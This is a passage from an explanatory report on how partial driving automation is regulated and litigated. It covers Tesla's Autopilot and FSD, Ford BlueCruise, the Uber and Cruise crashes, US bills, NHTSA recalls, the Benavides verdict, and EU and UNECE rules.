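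Smith notes that the edition cited in California's rules in 2021 lacked the passage about on-road testing, although later editions had it. Tesla therefore had the stronger argument under the text then in force, but its critics were closer to the purpose of the law, which was to supervise the development of self-driving cars while they still needed drivers.

The current rules are less favorable to Tesla. They cite the April 2021 edition of J3016 and cover cars "designed with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above. Tesla's goal is also much clearer than in 2020, because in June 2025 the company started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, using a version of the same software.

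A rule based on a company's goals could cover too many systems, because many carmakers sell Level 2 systems, collect data from them and plan to offer something more automated. General Motors plans eyes-off driving from 2028, but that does not make every Super Cruise owner a test driver today. A reasonable standard would be whether the company intends to turn the feature already in customers' cars into a self-driving one. GM plans to introduce eyes-off driving with a new model, whereas Tesla told buyers for years that software updates would make the cars they already owned drive themselves. By that standard, Full Self-Driving is a test and Super Cruise is not. It is unclear whether the DMV will interpret its new wording this way.

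The classification matters because the two levels call for different safety practices. Koopman argues that a company testing a Level 4 system should use skilled safety drivers, following a separate SAE standard, while a company selling a Level 2 system should show that it is acceptably safe with ordinary drivers, including ones who become complacent. California checks test safety through its permits, but no American agency checks before sale whether a Level 2 system is safe with ordinary drivers.

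### Why trials draw scrutiny

The Volvos that Uber took to Arizona became part of a larger test fleet there. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car.

The NTSB's 2019 report describes failures by both the software and the driver. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. By the time it recognized the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to avoid her. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, to prevent false alarms. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off while the test software was driving. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

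The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Her inattention was much like that of the San Antonio driver in the Ford, even though watching the car was her job. Uber had a camera facing her but seldom reviewed the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

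The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing causes. It recommended that states require companies to submit a safety plan, including measures against driver inattention, before testing begins. The crash is good evidence that training and pay do not keep people attentive, but weaker evidence that a permit would have saved Herzberg, since a company can promise to supervise its drivers and then fail to do so.

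Permits let a state stop a company quickly. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with drivers on board.

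California imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo on November 11, 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. It was the second such pause of the year. The company had earlier recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway rides after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

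The Philadelphia crash also happened in a work zone, but Ford had no permit for BlueCruise that a state could restrict. The remaining options were a federal defect investigation, a lawsuit, or a voluntary change by Ford.

Permits also make failures easier to attribute. When a Waymo car with no driver enters a closed road, the company is clearly responsible. When a partially automated car makes a similar mistake, it can count as driver error rather than a defect, because the driver was supposed to prevent it.

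### What Washington has proposed

In its 2026 report on the two Ford crashes, the NTSB concluded that the lack of federal guidance had led to safety-critical gaps in the design of partial automation. It said carmakers had not done enough to offset known limitations, make safety features run together, or keep drivers involved.

In letters dated April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on these points and asked NHTSA for binding rules on driver monitoring, data recording and crash notification. The guidelines would be voluntary, so even if the government did everything the NTSB asked, carmakers would still decide the limits on speed and the pairing of safety features.

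The NTSB also used the letters to close several older requests. In 2017 it had asked NHTSA to make carmakers report the miles their customers drive with automation on, which researchers need to calculate crash rates. It has now closed that request as "unacceptable action," and it does not ask for mileage in any of its new recommendations to NHTSA. The NTSB wanted answers within 90 days. NHTSA had not replied by late June, according to Covington.

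In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi pressed the Transportation Department on whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

Most federal proposals of 2026 concern self-driving cars instead.

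| Proposal | What it covers | Effect on partial automation | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Levels 3 to 5 | None | A House subcommittee approved it 12–11 in February |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | Vehicle safety in general | Limits on advertising, and information for buyers | The House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved it |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Roads and transit, with rules for automated trucks and buses | None | Another House committee approved it 62–2 in May |
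| NHTSA standards for driving behavior | Self-driving cars | None | NHTSA is planning to seek comments |

The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would direct NHTSA to require a safety case from manufacturers, according to a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). The safety case would have to cover topics such as responding to school buses and emergency vehicles and obeying local traffic law.

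Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles. That could weaken or end California's permit system, depending on the final wording. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against the current draft, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. Testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could deploy cars commercially without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. If the bill passed in this form, California's rules for self-driving tests and driver assistance would differ less, because testers would face less state control while driver assistance would face no new requirements.

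NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wants to define the driving skills that an autonomous vehicle must have and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, Claims Journal reported. In June the agency withdrew a voluntary program for self-driving cars proposed under President Biden. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety groups had complained that a voluntary program was too weak. NHTSA has also proposed dropping requirements such as a brake pedal for cars that humans will never drive.

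Of these proposals, only the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would change anything for partial automation. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), the text prepared for the committee in May, would ban carmakers from leading a reasonable consumer to believe that a Level 2 system is self-driving or is more capable than it is. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, would enforce the ban.

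A carmaker would also have to tell the buyer, before or at first use, what the system can and cannot do and which tasks remain the driver's, and get the buyer to confirm receiving this information. Owner's manuals would have to describe the system's limitations. That might have obliged Ford to disclose that its cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph.

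The bill seems to define a purchaser as the first buyer or lessee, so someone who buys the car used or borrows it would not get the disclosure. Information alone is also unlikely to be enough, since some drivers in Volvo's test-track experiment crashed despite their training. The bill sets no performance standard for Level 2 and does not require driver monitoring.

The bill would also write the April 2021 edition of J3016 into federal law as the default definition of the levels. A company could still sell a Level 2 system without a permit, but it could no longer advertise the system as self-driving. The bill would not resolve the design-intent dispute, but it would make it riskier for a company to describe the same product one way to regulators and another way to customers.

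None of this was close to becoming law in late 2026. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) reported in June that House leaders planned to combine the Modernization Act with the BUILD America 250 Act. Their report, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describes a committee vote despite its title. After Democrats won the House in November, transport campaigners urged them to abandon the BUILD America bill. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the negotiations, said they would not be "starting from scratch," according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

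## What can regulators and courts do after a crash?

No American agency checks partial automation before sale, so most public control begins after something has gone wrong. NHTSA can press a manufacturer to issue a recall, a state can act against misleading advertising, and injured people can sue. Tesla has faced all three, so its cases provide much of the evidence on how well they work.

### From complaint to recall

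NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation reads owners' complaints, crash reports filed under the Standing General Order, and the death and injury claims that makers must report. If its staff notice a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation and send the maker questions. They then either close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, in which they test vehicles, study crash data in detail and often question competing makers.

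If the investigators conclude that a car has a safety defect, they normally take their findings to the maker, which usually files a recall itself. It must then notify owners and fix the cars for free. If the maker refuses to file a recall, NHTSA can order one, and the maker can fight the order in court, though few cases get that far.

The law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk of crashes, deaths or injuries, but it sets no threshold. NHTSA weighs how often a failure happens and how severe the consequences tend to be. In April 2026 it closed an inquiry into Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets Tesla owners move a parked car with a phone app. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA knew of about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million cars, none of which caused injuries. By contrast,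 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, one of them fatal, were enough for NHTSA to begin an engineering analysis of Autopilot.

Partial automation makes the test harder to apply because the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, so a maker can blame almost any crash on the driver for missing them. Courts faced a similar argument in the 1970s, when wheels broke on some General Motors pickups and the company blamed owners for overloading the trucks. In 1975 a federal appeals court held that a vehicle can have a defect even if owners' abuse causes the failures, as long as the abuse is predictable.

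According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect," particularly if the behavior is foreseeable from the system's design. Makers can easily foresee that a driver will look at a navigation screen for too long. It is less clear how far they must plan for someone who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor, although they know that people do this.

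### The Autopilot inquiry

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot on August 13, 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at the scene of an earlier accident. It later revised the list to 16 crashes. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

Detailed data existed for 11 of these crashes. None of the 11 drivers braked or steered between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars had registered hands on the wheel. Nine had received no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine had received none since last switching Autopilot on. Most of the drivers had apparently satisfied Tesla's attention check but still failed to react.

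NHTSA upgraded the case in June 2022. By the time it closed the engineering analysis, the inquiry covered just over two million cars, up from an estimated 830,000 at the upgrade. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing document, describes a review of 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash had nothing to do with the inquiry. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

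| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path, though an attentive driver had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe | 211 | 13 |
| The driver's steering unintentionally switched off lane centering, and the car left the road | 111 | None |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | None |

Fourteen people died, all in frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 19 of the 109 frontal crashes the agency could time, the hazard had been visible for more than ten seconds. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a highway in Warrenton, Virginia, in a fatal crash. The fatal Tesla crashes in Williston and Delray Beach had happened in much the same way, so the problem persisted in newer cars.

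The 111 crashes in the second group fit the mode confusion described earlier. In 43 of the 55 that NHTSA studied most closely, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering overrode Autopilot.

NHTSA also questioned twelve other makers and tested some of their cars. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing a weak check on drivers with a system that would operate in a wide range of conditions. It did not rely on crash rates because most other makers, unlike Tesla, learn of crashes when customers file claims. Even Tesla largely receives data only when a crash sets off an airbag or another explosive restraint, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag. Given these gaps, it was sensible to judge the circumstances of each crash. The analysis is good evidence that Tesla's design allowed avoidable crashes, but it cannot show whether Teslas crashed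 more often than other cars with partial automation.

After several conversations with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars across every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla conceded in the filing that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse," but it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings, a simpler way to switch the system on, extra checks on roads other than highways, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive.

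A recall came 28 months after the first evaluation. Between August 2022 and August 2023, while the engineering analysis was under way, NHTSA added 68 frontal crashes to its count, four of them fatal.

### Did the remedy work?

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had received the software update by January 2026. Recalls that require a dealer visit usually leave a much larger share of cars unrepaired.

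It is less clear whether the update solved the problem. NHTSA opened a new inquiry, known as a recall query, on the same day it closed the old one. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars, none with recorded injuries, and concerns from the agency's own early tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall left out other Tesla updates that seemed to address the same problems.

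The 20 crashes may even be a sign that the recall helped. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the three groups in the 13 months to the end of August 2023, about 17 a month. At that pace, about 75 would have happened between the recall and the new inquiry. But the 20 are probably not a full count, because the agency was listing reasons to investigate and some crashes would not yet have been reported to it. A proper comparison would also need the miles that people drove with Autopilot before and after the update.

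NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query. The delay matters beyond Tesla because comparing crashes in two million cars before and after they got stricter alerts could be the best available evidence on whether such alerts prevent crashes.

### An add-on that no carmaker sold

NHTSA's recall power extends to vehicle equipment, including parts that owners buy separately. The agency is now testing how well this power works for software in its probe of Comma.ai, a startup that sells a device that takes over steering and speed control in ordinary cars. The device runs openpilot, the software fitted to the cars in Wang and Zhou's takeover study. According to TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe*, the device works with more than 350 models from 27 carmakers.

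On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 30,000 Comma devices (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In all five crashes, a car with the device hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on in several of the crashes and suspects that it did not adequately detect or respond to the vehicles ahead.

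The five crashes amount to one for every 6,000 devices, compared with one for every 9,600 cars for the 211 frontal Autopilot crashes. These rates show why NHTSA would take five crashes seriously, although they don't establish which system is worse, because the periods differ and neither rate accounts for miles driven.

This kind of failure is familiar. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, Comma concedes on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair openpilot's cruise control and that the software deliberately limits how hard it brakes. NHTSA quoted Comma's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have." Like Tesla, Comma tells drivers they must always be ready to take over, and its device watches them with a camera.

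It is harder to decide who has to fix the software. In February 2026, in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of Comma's openpilot modified by outside developers. Comma can update its own software, but it does not write FrogPilot. NHTSA might ask Comma to stop its devices from running modified versions, but that would remove much of what its customers value about an open system.

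The agency has stopped Comma once before. In 2016 it sent Hotz questions about the safety of his first product, and he canceled it before it went on sale. He then released the software for anyone to use.

### California's case over names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles could act against Tesla without a crash because it licenses manufacturers and dealers and can punish misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability," and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat." Tesla had used this marketing since May 2021. The cars could not drive themselves then and still cannot, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

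An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days each. On December 16 the DMV adopted the judge's finding that the names were misleading but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving." By February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it kept its dealer license.

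Tesla changed its marketing quickly once the threat to its sales had a deadline, but by then the marketing had been running for more than four years. Research finds that a system's name influences what people expect of it, so the change may help new buyers form more accurate expectations. It does not affect the software in cars already on the road, and Tesla paid no fine.

### Who pays when someone is hurt?

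The person behind the wheel of a partially automated car is legally its driver, so prosecutors and insurers usually look first at that person's liability. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Its driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. Pennsylvania authorities charged the driver in the Philadelphia Ford crash with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence.

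In July 2026 the sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, arrested a Tesla driver on a manslaughter charge, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The charge appears to concern the crash in which the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot.

Victims can also sue the maker, but they must show that the product was defective or its warnings inadequate. For years, juries sided with Tesla. The driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The next major case differed because the people hurt had never agreed to supervise the system.

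On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was badly injured.

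Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective and let the case go to trial. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

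Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The appeal was pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

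Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, and notes that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million. The states argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

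The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects more fundamentally that the verdict makes carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. The objection has some merit, since no federal rule specified how Tesla should monitor drivers or where Autopilot could run, and a jury judged its choices years later. But the lack of a rule is also why a jury decided the question. If Congress or NHTSA had set a standard, Tesla would have known in advance what it had to build and could have cited its compliance as evidence of reasonable care.

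### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where early accounts blamed the operators although the information in the control room was misleading.

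After the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, despite failures in its software and its supervision of drivers. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Makers reply that they warn drivers to keep watching, through owner's manuals, on-screen messages and alerts, and that drivers can brake at any moment. In its motion after the Benavides trial, Tesla argued that no failure to warn had caused the crash. The reply is persuasive in that case, since McGee presumably knew that he should not be searching the floor for a phone at 62 mph. He had far more control than Elish's operators, and the jury reasonably gave him two thirds of the blame.

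A warning is a weaker defense when the claim is that the design was bad. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, McGee believed that Autopilot would prevent a crash, and the Volvo test-track experiment showed how readily people form that belief even after training. Most of the drivers who hit emergency vehicles had received no alert until the last minute. A maker can repeat general warnings in a manual without changing anything about the car. If it could have prevented foreseeable misuse at little cost, for instance by keeping the system off roads with cross traffic, it is still at fault even if the driver is too. The Benavides verdict, which divided fault by percentage, reflects this better than a criminal trial can, because a criminal court decides whether the driver is guilty, and the maker is usually not a defendant.

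### What after-the-fact control can do

Investigating real crashes can turn up problems that nobody thought to test for before the cars were sold. The Autopilot inquiry began with crashes into parked fire trucks and police cars, but investigators went on to find 256 crashes of two other kinds, in which drivers had unintentionally switched off lane centering or the car had lost grip on the road. Software updates also let a maker correct a mistake in nearly every car within weeks.

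But the process can only begin once enough crashes have happened and someone has reported them. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had filed late, to check whether any were still missing and whether those received were complete (NHTSA (2025)). In comments to the agency, Wallace, McCarty and Lohr of Consumer Reports warned that a serious crash could go unreported because of how a maker chooses to access its vehicles' data. A company that collects less information about its customers' crashes will have fewer to report and may therefore face fewer investigations.

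A recall also binds only the company that files it. NHTSA had information from twelve other makers when it closed the Autopilot case, but its findings did not require any of them to act. The two fatal Ford crashes happened within three months of Tesla's recall, in cars whose driver monitoring also had gaps. NHTSA had to open a separate inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025.

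Damages might put more pressure on the whole industry, because any maker could be sued next. The Benavides award is the largest of its kind against Tesla, yet it equals roughly one day of the company's revenue. Most lawsuits also end in private settlements. In April 2024, just before the trial over the Mountain View crash was due to begin, Tesla settled confidentially with the driver's family.

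## How do Europe and China regulate driver assistance?

In the European Union, a government authority must examine an example of a car and approve the type before the maker can sell it, whereas carmakers in the United States certify their own cars. The maker may apply in any member country, and an ordinary approval then holds in all 27. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components. It says that European Teslas run different software from American ones, so the two versions cannot be compared directly.

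European authorities test cars against technical rules, many of which come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). One of these rules has long covered steering, so the authorities had some authority over lane centering from the start.

### From Regulation 79 to Regulation 171

UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, lets software steer continuously only to assist a driver who is holding the wheel. If the driver lets go, the car must show a warning within 15 seconds, add a sound by 30 seconds and stop steering within another 30 seconds. The car may change lanes only when the driver requests it with the turn signal, and only on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Lane centering may not produce more than 3 meters per second squared of sideways acceleration, so at 70 mph it can follow only curves with a radius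 of about 1,070 feet or more.

For years these limits made Tesla's Autopilot less capable in Europe than in America. A maker that wanted to exceed them had to request an exemption. RDW notes that Ford obtained one for hands-free motorway driving with BlueCruise.

A newer rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), has been in force since September 2024 and covers Level 2 systems that go beyond those limits. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must give an alert, normally with a sound or vibration as well as a message. It must strengthen the alert within three more seconds and, at most five seconds later, tell the driver to take over. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop no later than 18 seconds after the driver looked away, by which time a car at 70 mph has covered about 1,850 feet.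 If this happens more than once, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip.

Under the regulation, looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds can be enough to end an alert, as it was in the San Antonio Ford. But the maker must also have a way of dealing with repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road. This clause covers the San Antonio driver's behavior, although the regulation, unlike Euro NCAP's voluntary ratings, sets no number for it.

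The regulation distinguishes maneuvers that the driver commands, maneuvers that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and maneuvers that the system starts by itself after notifying the driver. Before any lane change, the software must check that a faster vehicle coming up behind will not have to brake too hard. The gap it needs is

*s* = *uA* + *u*² / 2*b* + *vt*

where *u* is how much faster the other vehicle is going, *A* the 0.4 seconds before it starts to brake, *b* its deceleration (at most 3 meters per second squared), *v* the car's own speed and *t* a safety margin of one second. If the car is doing 62 mph and the other vehicle 81, the gap must be at least 140 feet. If the car is doing only 50 mph, it must be 197 feet. When the sensors detect nothing, the software must assume that a vehicle is just beyond their range and traveling at the speed limit, or at 81 mph if the limit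 is higher. On a fast motorway, a car whose rear sensors reach 160 feet may therefore change lanes at 62 mph but not at 50.

Before approval, the authority must run or witness track tests and assess the car in real traffic. In one track test, the car follows another vehicle at 43 mph, and that vehicle swerves away three seconds before it would hit a stopped one. This resembles the Philadelphia crash, though the Ford there was going 72 mph. The tests check that the car can do what its maker has declared, so not every car has to pass at the same speed. But the maker must disclose the system's limits to the authority and justify any that the car cannot detect.

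After approval, makers must also notify the authority of any crash they learn of that injured someone or set off an airbag if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash. NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. Once a year, makers must report how far customers drove with the system active, how often drivers failed to respond to alerts, and what share of the distance they drove with a set speed above the limit. American makers do not have to report such mileage. The European regulation does not require anyone to publish the reports.

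The 2024 text left the section on system-initiated maneuvers blank. In January 2026, delegates in Geneva endorsed an amendment that allows them. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group in Brussels, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a car may perform them hands-free on motorways, but that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel on all other roads. According to UNECE meeting notes, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but warned that the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The governing committee adopted the amendment in June, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3*.

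### Duties that cover every new car

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) also requires cars to warn distracted drivers, whether or not the car has partial automation. This requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to every newly registered car since July 2026. Above about 31 mph, the car must give the warning when the driver has looked down, away from the road, for three and a half seconds. Regulation 171 allows five seconds when the car is steering itself.

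The other duty is to carry an event data recorder, which has been required in all new cars since July 2024. It must store speed, braking and the state of the car's safety systems just before, during and just after a collision. The UN's technical rule for the recorders also lists the status of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, if the car has them. American rules do not require recorders to store that status.

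### Tesla's application

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) did not fit the existing European rules, so Tesla applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, explains that an applicant must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the current rules require. One country can then approve it provisionally, other countries can choose to recognize that approval, and the member states vote on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

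Heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reported that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD on April 10, 2026, after testing it for more than 18 months. Drivers using FSD may take their hands off the wheel if they watch the road and can take over immediately.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the agency carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers (about 1.1 million miles) that test cars had driven in Europe with the system, and compared these cars with recent Teslas that did not have it. Its own specialists reviewed Tesla's statistics. Makers normally report to the authority once a year, but RDW made Tesla report monthly.

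This is a far more thorough review than any American agency performs before sale, but it could reveal little about serious crashes. According to Tesla's American figures, people driving Teslas themselves have a major collision about once every two million miles, so a system with no safety benefit might well have had none in 1.1 million miles of testing. The test drivers also presumably knew they were testing, so the data are weak evidence of how owners behave after months of use.

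By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven some 24 million kilometers with the system, and RDW reported no "relevant incidents." At the American rate for manual driving, about seven major collisions would be expected over that distance. The result is encouraging if RDW counts any major collision as relevant, but RDW did not define the term. When it announced the approval, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance because of its strict monitoring. By June it claimed only that the system was "at least as safe," which is what the exemption requires.

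Reuters' investigation of Tesla's safety claims, published in May, led to a dispute over the data Tesla had given RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reported that Tesla had supplied the self-published statistics that independent researchers had criticized. Two days later, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied having been misled. Outsiders cannot fully verify RDW's checks because it withholds information that manufacturers consider commercially sensitive.

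Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognized the Dutch approval by June 12, according to ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch, and Italy was the most populous to begin a rollout, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

Other countries objected, mostly over speed. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reported that Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. Drivers could set it to go up to 50% over the limit. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h (31 mph), that allows 75 km/h, which raises the stopping distance from about 41 feet to 86 by the earlier formula. The original Regulation 171 does not let drivers set a standing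 margin above the limit.

Tesla then lowered the system's speed margin from 50% to 10%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported on November 3 that RDW had approved the change, which cuts the stopping distance on that street to about 49 feet. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW says the new name will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for drivers.

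France had planned to vote against EU authorization of Tesla's assisted driving technology, but later decided to run its own tests. On December 4 its transport minister announced that France would vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France wants closer monitoring of the rollout on its roads.

The EU committee has scheduled its vote for December 15, after a postponement and two meetings without a vote. Approval requires at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of that population, so the system would be very unlikely to pass if both opposed it. A rejection would cancel the national approvals already granted.

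The vote will affect more than Tesla, because if the countries authorize an exemption, the European Commission must start adapting the general rules to allow the technology, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC objects that a closed committee is in effect making policy without giving safety groups a formal chance to comment. This criticism of the procedure is fair, though the larger countries did get Tesla to make real changes before the system reached their roads.

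### China after the Xiaomi crash

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire. Three university students died. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road, so traffic had to cross to the other side.

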